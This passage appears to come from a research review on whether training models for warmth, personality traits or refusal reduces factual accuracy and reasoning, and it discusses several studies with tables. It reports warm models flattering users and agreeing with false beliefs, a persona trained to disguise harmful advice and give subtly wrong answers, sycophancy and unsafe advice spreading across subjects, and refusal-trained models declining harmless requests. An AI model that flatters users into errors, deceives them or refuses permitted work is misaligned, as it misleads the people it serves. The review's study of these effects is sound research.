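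The effect of sadness also varied more than the average suggests. It greatly widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o. We therefore can't assume a warm model will be least accurate with sad users, although three of the five were.

Only 3.4 points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs come from sycophancy, the warm models' greater readiness to go along with what the user said. The preprint's regression puts the gap at 7.6 points when the user states no belief and 11.0 points when the user states a false one.

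### What the original study ruled out

On GSM8K, no model's accuracy changed significantly. The largest fall was for Mistral Small, from 84.9% to 82.2%, and two models improved slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the only exception, but GPT-4o also fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%, and the 95% confidence intervals for its two scores do not overlap.

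The models' drops in MMLU score do not match their increases in factual errors. Llama 8B's score fell the most, but it made almost no additional errors on plain questions. Mistral Small's score was the same before and after training, yet its errors rose the most. This suggests that warmth training did not simply erase knowledge, since that should have hurt the same models on both measures.

Reply length explains little of the effect. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

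Refusals complicate the comparison between the original and warm models. The error rates exclude refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where refusals counted as correct. The original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version refused 50. Llama 8B showed a similar drop. If both warm Llama models got all the extra answers wrong, this would add between four and five percentage points to their medical error rates. The true effect must be smaller, and the other three models showed no such drop in refusals on medical questions.

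The most important control was cold training. The researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same replies, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the type of message, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that warmth itself caused the warm models' loss of accuracy.

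In the preprint, however, cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%. The warm and cold versions of that model differ by almost 12 points, but warmth accounts for less than 5 of them. Cold training may have helped because the researchers capped replies at 300 tokens, which could cut off a long answer before it reached a conclusion. They did not test this.

### The reply: training on neutral conversations

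Shi and colleagues objected that the original study had no neutral version, trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used warm rewrites based on Ibrahim's instructions, and one, which they call adaptive, matched the tone to the request. Adaptive replies were direct for mathematics and facts, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm only for emotional ones.

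They trained three models on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3 8B. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy for the original model, the neutral-trained model and the warm-trained model, in that order.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
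| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Across the three factual tests and three models, neutral training lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points and warm training by 5.9. The drop from warm training is close to the 6.8-point average that Ibrahim and colleagues found on plain questions. If they had also trained a neutral version and it had lost as much accuracy, they would have had no reason to attribute the loss to warmth.

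Individual results were mixed. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen scored lower after warm training than after neutral training, while DeepSeek scored higher. Across the ten tests that did not measure empathy, the warm version beat the neutral one in 16 of 30 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in three. Small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference, because Shi and colleagues report two different MedQA scores for the same untrained Llama, 55% and 59%.

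They blame distribution shift. ShareGPT consists of multi-turn conversations, while most of their tests are single questions with definite answers. In their view, training on ShareGPT weakens the models' ability to answer such questions, whatever the tone of the replies.

### What the GSM8K scores measure

Llama's fall from 39% to 25% after neutral training is the most striking evidence that ordinary chat data can damage a model's math ability. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured the same model, before any added training, at 77% on the same test when they asked it to work through each problem before answering. Shi's prompt told the model to be direct and concise and to return only a number in JSON.

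The score is also very sensitive to changes in the prompt that have nothing to do with arithmetic. The jump to 65% with Ibrahim's warm instructions alone probably came from Llama writing out more of its working. In a later experiment on a sample of 200 problems, adding a sentence about the user's emotions, sometimes despair, raised the untrained model's score from 44% to 55%.

The neutral-trained model therefore probably wrote less of its working than the warm one, or broke the answer format more often. Shi and colleagues do not report how many errors had these causes, so we cannot be certain. DeepSeek's score fell from 82% to 55%, possibly for a related reason. It normally reasons at length before it answers, and training it to imitate ChatGPT's short replies may have made it do so less. Users would still get worse answers, but a developer could fix this problem more easily than a loss of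 mathematical knowledge.

### Training data closer to the tests

To test their explanation, Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. It included training problems from GSM8K and MedQA, logic puzzles, safety questions and 800 mental-health conversations. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other with a tone suited to each source.

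Warm training on this dataset reduced accuracy far less. GSM8K scores fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 points for Qwen, and did not change for DeepSeek. Practice on similar problems explains some of this, but no warm model lost more than 3 points on either TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and the training data included no examples from those tests.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data's content. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the other, so each model trained for about 150 steps instead of about 500. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on a random ShareGPT sample of the same size, so the shorter training could account for much of the improvement.

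The smaller dataset also increased warmth less than warm ShareGPT training did on CounselBench, which scores the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Warm ShareGPT training raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. The smaller dataset raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and Qwen's score fell. Other measures of empathy did show gains from the smaller dataset, but it may have preserved accuracy partly because it changed the models' behaviour less.

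Tone did affect honesty. Shi and colleagues used the same disinformation questions as Ibrahim but scored whether the model stuck to its beliefs when a prompt pressed it to contradict them. One prompt, for example, demands an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. After training on the smaller dataset, Llama passed 27% of these tests when the training replies were warm and 42% when they were adaptive. The figures were 22% and 51% for Qwen, and 55% and 62% for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions of all three models also scored higher after training on ShareGPT.

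This is some of the best evidence in the reply that warmth itself reduces accuracy, but the adaptive replies differed in more than tone. Some showed the model firmly correcting a user's mistake, so they taught it to disagree as well as to sound less friendly. Under either explanation, developers can take much the same approach, using warm replies where users need comfort and including examples of the model correcting people.

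### Emotional users and an empathy reward

Shi and colleagues also built EMOFACT, a set of factual questions with an emotional sentence added. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and made eight versions of each, with the user expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation either before or after the question. The question itself stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the emotional sentence.

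Emotion lowered accuracy most on medical reasoning, where five of the six models did worse. The original Llama dropped the most, from 43% to 29%, and sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm version dropped only from 53% to 49%. On the three factual tests that both groups used, emotion lowered the warm Llama's accuracy by about two points on average and left the original's unchanged. It lowered the accuracy of both DeepSeek versions by slightly less than two points.

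These results seem to contradict Ibrahim's finding that warmth reduced accuracy more when users expressed sadness. But the warm models here were trained on the smaller dataset, which made them only slightly warmer. Shi and colleagues did not run EMOFACT on the models trained on warm ShareGPT replies, which are much closer to Ibrahim's. They also reported no neutral version for comparison.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning. The group trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 emotional messages, with another language model scoring each reply for how well it understood the user's feelings ($a$), how warmly it expressed this ($b$) and how well it met the user's unspoken need ($c$). The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores,

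$$R = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which punishes a low score on any of them. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5, whereas their ordinary average is 0.75. Two smaller terms discouraged very long replies and rewarded general quality.

The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its GSM8K score stayed at 87%, and its logic, programming and medical exam scores held steady or rose slightly. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on the disinformation questions fell from 26% to 20%. The drop in honesty was measured on 125 questions and could easily be chance, while the TriviaQA drop is at the edge of what chance would explain. Because there was a single training run and no neutral reward for comparison, the experiment can show only that empathy training need not harm mathematics. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern of steady mathematics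 and weaker recall with supervised fine-tuning.

### Comparing the cold and neutral controls

The results of the two controls appear to conflict, but the experiments had almost nothing in common except that both used ShareGPT conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on the conversations in a cold style and saw little or no damage, while Shi and colleagues trained on them in their original style and saw a lot.

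| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models with a control | Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| Control replies | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | ChatGPT's original replies |
| Factual answers | Free text, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |

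The amount of training is probably the most important difference. If each conversation counts as one example, Ibrahim's open models trained for about 200 steps, and Shi's trained for about 500 at twice the learning rate, so the weights of Shi's models could have moved several times as far from their starting point. Where the loss is curved, damage grows faster than the distance moved, so heavy training on chat could cause forgetting that light training does not.

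Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both groups trained, and its results fit this explanation. Light warmth training barely affected its accuracy on plain questions, while heavier training lowered its TruthfulQA score by 9 points and its TriviaQA score by 6. However, the two groups scored the answers differently, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of this model. Nobody has run both controls on the same model with the same settings.

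GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in Ibrahim's experiment, so its general writing style cannot explain the difference between them. The preprint's wording suggests that GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing warmth from the warm ones. If so, any fact it had softened or dropped while adding warmth would probably be missing from the cold replies too, and the cold models' good results would be stronger evidence that tone caused the errors. The cold control is flawed for GPT-4o, however, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate than its warm version to keep training stable.

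In Shi's experiment, the neutral replies came straight from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, while a language model had rewritten the warm ones. Rewriting could have corrected mistakes or made the reasoning steps clearer, which would make neutral training look worse than warm training. Xie and colleagues found that rewording the replies used in refusal training can preserve a lot of accuracy, even when the disposition being trained stays the same. A fairer control would have the same model rewrite the neutral replies without changing their tone.

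The choice of tests also made it harder for Shi and colleagues to detect the effect that Ibrahim reported. On a multiple-choice question, a warm model has to pick an answer, so it can't just call a conspiracy theory "fascinating". Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, language research and politics, and most of these questions have no agreed answer. The untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Shi and colleagues did not test any of their models on factual questions in which the user had included a wrong answer, where warmth had the largest effect in the original study.

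### Does it matter what the warm dialogues contain?

If training a model to be warm also teaches it to go along with people, the cause may be the conversations it is trained on. In most of them, the user is cooperative and the assistant helps, so warmth and compliance usually appear together. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate the two. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ShareGPT conversations so that the user is skeptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant stays warm and calming without giving in.

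They compared training on warm replies to difficult users with ordinary warm rewriting, using four models of three to eight billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests and with 265 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, which is a test of safety rather than factual accuracy. Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models more compliant with harmful requests than before. Training on warm replies to difficult users made all four less compliant on both tests and still made them warmer.

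Cheung and Yang had to rewrite both the users' messages and the assistant's replies to make the models safer and warmer. When they changed only the users' messages, the models became safer but no warmer on average. A developer who wants both safety and warmth seems to need examples in which the assistant is kind to a user who is not being agreeable.

The evidence is weaker than the consistent direction of the results suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the researchers' method and ordinary warmth training was significant in only three of eight cases, two of them for Llama. The researchers had used Llama and one of the two safety tests to choose this personality trait from ten candidates. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as an apology. Calming replies often contain apologies, so this scoring may have made the method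 look better than it is.

The study also complicates Ibrahim's finding that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate twenty times as high as Ibrahim's and made up to five passes through their data. As with factual accuracy, heavier training may weaken refusals even if lighter training does not.

On MMLU, the models trained with difficult users lost between 1.5 and 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang do not give scores for ordinary warmth training, so we cannot tell whether better dialogues help models retain knowledge. They note that warmth training makes models worse at following a multiple-choice format, which could explain part of Llama 8B's much larger MMLU drop in the original study.

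For each model, they also estimated one direction in its internal activations that corresponded to warmth and another that corresponded to compliance, and measured the cosine between them. They did not examine gradients. They expected ordinary warmth training to leave the two directions more closely aligned than their own method did. The cosine was slightly lower with their method for three models and higher for Qwen. In Llama, however, ordinary warmth training had already reduced the cosine from 0.85 to 0.03, and that model was still much less safe than the one trained with difficult users. The alignment of these two directions is therefore a poor explanation of why their method works.

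### Lost ability, yielding or forgetting

Warmth training has not clearly reduced any model's mathematical ability. All five of Ibrahim's models kept their GSM8K scores when they had room to show their working. The large losses in Shi's experiments occurred with neutral replies as well as warm ones, and the Llama scores probably reflect how the model set out its answers.

Forgetting from mismatched data best explains most of the damage in Shi's ShareGPT experiments, since adding warmth made so little difference on average. It explains Ibrahim's original results less well, because Ibrahim's cold models were trained on the same conversations and kept their accuracy. If the conversations themselves had caused the damage, the cold models should have lost accuracy too.

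The remaining explanation, which Ibrahim and colleagues favour, is that warmth training changes how the model trades accuracy against pleasing the user. This fits the larger accuracy gaps when users are sad or state false beliefs. It also fits some of the evidence from prompts, which cannot cause forgetting. In Shi's experiments, telling GPT-4o-mini to be warmer lowered its GSM8K score steadily, from 91.5% with the most neutral prompt to 84.6% with the warmest. The same warm prompt lowered Llama 8B's TruthfulQA score from 74% to 58%, a bigger drop than either kind of ShareGPT training caused. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, a warm prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by more than four points.

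Warm models also made more errors than the originals when the user had not stated an opinion, so yielding to stated opinions is only part of the trade-off. Some of the preprint's examples suggest that the models still accommodated the user in a looser way. When asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters, the warm Llama 8B described the various theories and encouraged the user to "keep exploring". In other examples, there was nothing to accommodate. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm GPT-4o chose the Second World War and then mentioned the significant American role in it. The preprint does not show the original models' answers to these questions, so warmth may not have caused every such mistake.

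No independent group appears to have repeated the original experiment with the same models and questions, and none of the three studies trained a model released in 2026. The evidence so far is reasonably good that light warmth training makes models more accommodating and less accurate, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the original study had no neutral control. The most informative missing result is how neutral-trained models respond to a sad user with a false belief. If they do as badly as the warm models, most of the loss of accuracy comes from the training data, whereas if they do much better, it comes from warmth.

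## Do other personality traits change reasoning scores?

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In people, conscientiousness tends to go with better academic results and neuroticism with worse performance on cognitive tests. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models trained to have these traits show the same pattern. They used Llama 3 models, which are now two generations out of date, but few later studies have trained models on such a range of traits and also tested their mathematics.

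They started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they fine-tuned a small model on posts by the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring thirds of authors. This small model then influenced a 70-billion-parameter model as it wrote replies in everyday social situations. At each step, the score for every possible next token was

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{small}}.$$

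Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and 70B with LoRA on 100,000 short replies, 10,000 for each end of each trait. The test prompts still specified which trait and level the model should adopt, so the scores combine the effects of training and role-play instructions.

The table shows the 70B model's percent accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. The score for the version trained to be high in the trait comes first, followed by the score for the low version. SocialIQA is a set of questions about people's motives and reactions.

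| Trait | GSM8K | MathQA | SocialIQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 58.6 |
| Openness | 85.8 / 76.2 | 43.3 / 42.6 | 50.3 / 50.4 | 55.2 / 52.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 86.4 / 81.7 | 43.0 / 43.3 | 50.9 / 46.8 | 55.6 / 50.8 |
| Extraversion | 85.1 / 86.7 | 43.2 / 42.7 | 50.0 / 50.3 | 54.5 / 56.7 |
| Agreeableness | 87.0 / 74.5 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 50.5 / 46.6 | 54.4 / 51.6 |
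| Neuroticism | 76.0 / 87.3 | 42.8 / 43.3 | 48.2 / 50.6 | 52.4 / 56.7 |

Models with high conscientiousness scored about five points higher on grade-school mathematics. Li and colleagues write that agreeableness helped social reasoning and had minimal impact on mathematics, but in their own results on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, agreeableness made a difference of 12.5 points, the largest of any trait. On SocialIQA, a social reasoning test, agreeableness and conscientiousness each made a difference of about four points.

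### Trait, style or answer format?

The gaps on GSM8K disappear on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, where all ten versions scored within a point of each other. They all scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, so a trait could still have lowered their scores. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, while MathQA only requires it to pick an option. The traits therefore probably affected how the models wrote their solutions more than how much mathematics they knew.

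The 8B model's results support the same conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning cut its GSM8K score from 64.7% to between 0.5% and 53.3%, depending on the trait, while its MathQA score rose slightly. Its MathQA scores were only about ten points above guessing, so this is weaker evidence. The lowest GSM8K scores probably come from answers that the grader could not parse, as with the similar collapse in one of Cai and colleagues' runs.

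Li and colleagues also trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. The rejected reply came from the opposite end of the same trait. With this method, the highly neurotic 70B model scored 15% on GSM8K and the low-neuroticism one 91%. In the 8B model the order reversed, with 72% for high neuroticism and 3% for low. It is hard to think of a temperament that would ruin arithmetic in one model and rescue it in the other.

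The highly agreeable 70B model trained with DPO scored 87% on GSM8K but only 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%. The original 70B model scored just 27% on CommonsenseQA, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to between 66% and 79%. Training on short replies to friends cannot have taught the model that much common sense. The common-sense tests account for almost all of the average improvement that Li and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning, so most of that improvement probably comes from following the test format better.

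The remaining difference could still be due to the style of the example texts. In one example, a friend has just helped the speaker out of a difficult situation. In the highly conscientious reply, the speaker suggests reviewing what happened to avoid similar trouble, while in the careless one, the speaker wants to forget about it and get a drink. The two sets of replies average 56 and 57 tokens, so length does not explain the difference in scores. But the conscientious replies have longer sentences and use a vocabulary about a third larger. A model that imitates methodical prose may also write out its mathematics more methodically.

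Trait and style may be impossible to separate fully, since people recognise a conscientious person partly by their methodical writing. A researcher could partly separate them by training a model on careful reasoning written in a slapdash tone. Training on a neutral version of the same dialogues would also help, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

Prompting the model to role-play a trait changed its scores more than supervised fine-tuning did. The original 70B model scored 33% on GSM8K when told it was a person with low conscientiousness, and 74% when told it had high conscientiousness. With fine-tuning, the gap was under five points. As with warmth, a prompt alone can therefore produce much of the apparent loss in reasoning.

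### Training a whole character

Later work trained models to adopt broader characters rather than single traits. Maiya and colleagues wrote a "constitution" for each persona, with about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease the user gently. For DPO, a larger model playing the persona wrote the preferred replies, and the ordinary replies of the model being trained served as the rejected ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the trained model on 10,000 reflections it wrote about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself.

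They tested general ability for three of their eleven personas. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts humanity's interests first, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one disguises harmful advice as helpful. None of the five tests covered mathematics or programming. The table gives percent accuracy on three of the tests, including ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

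| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC | 59.0 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
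| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC | 59.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona's scores fell noticeably. That is broadly right, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell about seven points with each of the two benign personas, several times the standard error of 1.2. Gemma showed no such loss, and Llama lost three points with one benign persona and a negligible amount with the other. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, all three Qwen personas gained between 8 and 11 points. Since the loving and misaligned personas both improved, the gain is unlikely to come from character.

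The misaligned persona scored lower because it learned to give wrong answers. Its constitution prescribes plausible but misleading answers, and its training examples included subtly wrong replies to ordinary questions. In Qwen, its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points while its MMLU score fell by less than one, which suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge.

The researchers suggest that the other personas may have lost so little because of a property of character training, or because LoRA kept the changes to the model small. They call their tests "by no means comprehensive" and suggest adding programming, creative writing and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They also trained a persona obsessed with logic and another that jumps to conclusions, and it would have been interesting to test both on mathematics.

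### Why steering can do more damage

Activation steering induces a trait without training. As a model reads and writes, each layer produces a vector of internal numbers, its activations. Researchers average these over replies that show a trait and over replies that do not, and take the difference as the trait's direction $v$. While the model is running, they add a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

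$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Runjin Chen and others (2025) called such directions persona vectors. According to Maiya and colleagues, Chen's team found that scores on tests such as MMLU tended to fall as the steering became stronger, and Esin Durmus and others had found something similar in 2024.

Steering and training can differ partly because this form of steering adds the same vector whatever the model is doing. A sarcasm vector is added at the same strength during long division as during a joke. With training, the change to the activations can depend on the input, so the model can learn to express the trait in conversation while its other text stays mostly the same.

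Maiya and colleagues also constrained training with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term that rewarded fluent imitation of the preferred replies. Steering doesn't adjust the later layers to the altered activations, and a large enough $\alpha$ gives those layers inputs that they never received in training. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, one steered Llama model answered in capitals and a very long chain of hyphenated words, while the trained version made sarcastic remarks in normal sentences.

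A judge model rated the trained personas more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. These figures may somewhat overstate the advantage of training, because the same model wrote the preferred replies used in training. Maiya and colleagues give no benchmark scores for their steered models, so the small losses from training and the larger ones from steering come from different experiments. A fair comparison would match the two methods on how strongly they express the trait and then test reasoning.

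### Changing the situation instead of the model

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can also shift when a prompt describes a situation it is in. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models, for instance, that they were in a vehicle and going through a divorce, then gave them a standard Big Five questionnaire. For the open model GPT-OSS-120b, they picked the situations that changed each trait score most and measured accuracy on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. They did not train any models, so the results could show at most a correlation between trait scores and reasoning scores.

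Even that association is doubtful. The paper describes rising neuroticism as the most consistently harmful change, yet average accuracy was higher than the default in every situation listed, including those that raised neuroticism by more than half. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came with a divorce at home, which the researchers chose because it lowered agreeableness. Several situations also appear under more than one trait. For example, divorce in a vehicle lowered conscientiousness and agreeableness and raised neuroticism, so its score cannot be attributed to any one trait.

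A more basic problem is that Yu and colleagues may have tested the baseline on a different set of questions from the other conditions. The default scores match whole numbers of correct answers on the full tests, which have 206 to 651 questions each, while the other scores look like results on about 50 questions per test. If so, the general improvement could mean only that the smaller sets were easier. Chance alone would also move the average by around two points with about 50 questions on each of seven tests.

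### How far a trained persona spreads

If a developer trains a disposition on one kind of conversation, it matters for reasoning whether the disposition stays there. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic on one subject, such as medicine, and counted how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

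$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope $b$ shows how fast the behaviour spreads to the other subject as it becomes stronger on the trained one. For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line held across models and training settings.

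Adjusting LoRA's rank or the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) changed the slope by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. LoRA may therefore explain why Maiya's personas kept their benchmark scores, but developers can't rely on it to confine a disposition to the conversations in the training data.

The choice of layers mattered more for unsafe advice. When the researchers trained only three layers at a time, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If both lines had an intercept of −0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 78% of the time with the first three layers trained and 59% with the last three trained.

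By contrast, models trained to be sycophantic were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers updated. All the subjects were kinds of advice, and the main experiments did not test reasoning, so we don't know whether a model trained to flatter people about legal questions would also accept their incorrect arithmetic. This seems likely enough to be worth checking, and training only the late layers would be a poor safeguard against it.

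Mukherjee and colleagues also steered one of the models towards unsafe advice. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and its spread showed no consistent trend with depth. This is further evidence that adding a direction to the activations does not reproduce what fine-tuning does, even when both produce the same kind of reply.

### Which traits have a real effect?

The evidence is strongest for conscientiousness. Li and colleagues induced high and low conscientiousness in models of two sizes, using prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The highly conscientious models beat the less conscientious ones on TruthfulQA in all six comparisons, by 5 to 26 points, but they beat the original model only after DPO. The evidence that a careless persona makes a model less truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence that a careful one makes it more truthful. The effect on mathematics is unclear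 because it is hard to separate from the effect of answer format.

High agreeableness beat low agreeableness on SocialIQA in all six comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. High conscientiousness did the same, so the benefit may come from playing any cooperative, sensible character. In mathematics, the 70B model scored higher with high agreeableness after supervised fine-tuning but slightly lower after DPO. The effect of neuroticism in mathematics changed direction with model size, and openness and extraversion had no consistent effect there.

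Even the better-supported effects come from two models of the same family, and they may not hold in others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 57 attributes in a prompt, such as age or risk tolerance, shift a model's opinions and decisions, and how training changes those shifts. In 40 of 42 cases, predictions based on another model's pattern of changes were less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every shift equally. The study didn't test reasoning problems, but a developer who wants to know how a conscientious persona affects a particular model's mathematics will probably have to measure it in that model.

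## Does training a model to refuse cost it reasoning, and can the cost be removed?

Researchers have treated refusal's conflict with reasoning as a gradient problem more explicitly than that of any other social disposition. In some experiments, training a reasoning model on a thousand examples of refusal cut its accuracy by half or more, while in others, refusal training caused almost no loss. The difference seems to depend more on who wrote the example refusals and how the model learned from them than on refusal itself.

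### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied a two-stage pipeline that trains a model first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, and fine-tuned all 32 billion parameters for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model reasons at length about the request before declining. The table gives percent accuracy on three reasoning tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

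| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average and removed about half of the harmful answers.

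Results for two other 32-billion-parameter models, the DeepSeek model and LIMO, fit less well with a simple trade-off between reasoning and safety. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 51% to 42%. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

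Part of the loss may come from models reasoning less, or refusing problems they could still solve. DirectRefusal teaches a model to replace long reasoning with six words, and Huang and colleagues do not report how long their models reasoned after training or whether they refused any mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on the same data and found that it answered only half of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. They also attribute the low word overlap between its mathematics answers before and after training to repeated refusal phrases, which would mean that the model was refusing some of the problems.

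The SafeChain paper reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) also found a gain on GPQA, but attributes it to the extra reasoning data and not to the safety training. The same paper presents a method that adds a safety reminder to the model's reasoning as it runs, without changing any parameters. Accuracy still fell by 2.2 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GPQA. As with warmth, a small part of the loss in accuracy can therefore occur without any training.

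### Removing the part that conflicts

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse through reinforcement learning and uses gradient projection to protect its reasoning. After a warm-up on 100 example refusals, the model writes its own replies to harmful requests. GPT-4o scores each reply on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. The training batches mix these requests with mathematics, programming and general problems.

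Sun and colleagues define a per-step tax by comparing a step on the reasoning data alone with a step that also includes the safety gradient $g_s$. Let $J_r$ be the average reasoning reward, $g_r$ the gradient of the corresponding loss and $\beta$ the weight on the reasoning data. The tax is then

$$J_r(\theta-\eta\beta g_r) - J_r(\theta-\eta(g_s+\beta g_r)) = -\eta\,(g_s\cdot g_r) + O(\eta^2),$$

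where $O(\eta^2)$ stands for curvature and other terms that shrink at least as fast as the square of the step size. In the earlier two-parameter example, where $g_r = (3,1)$, $g_s = (-1,2)$ and the learning rate is 0.01, the tax is 0.01 although the reasoning loss still falls.

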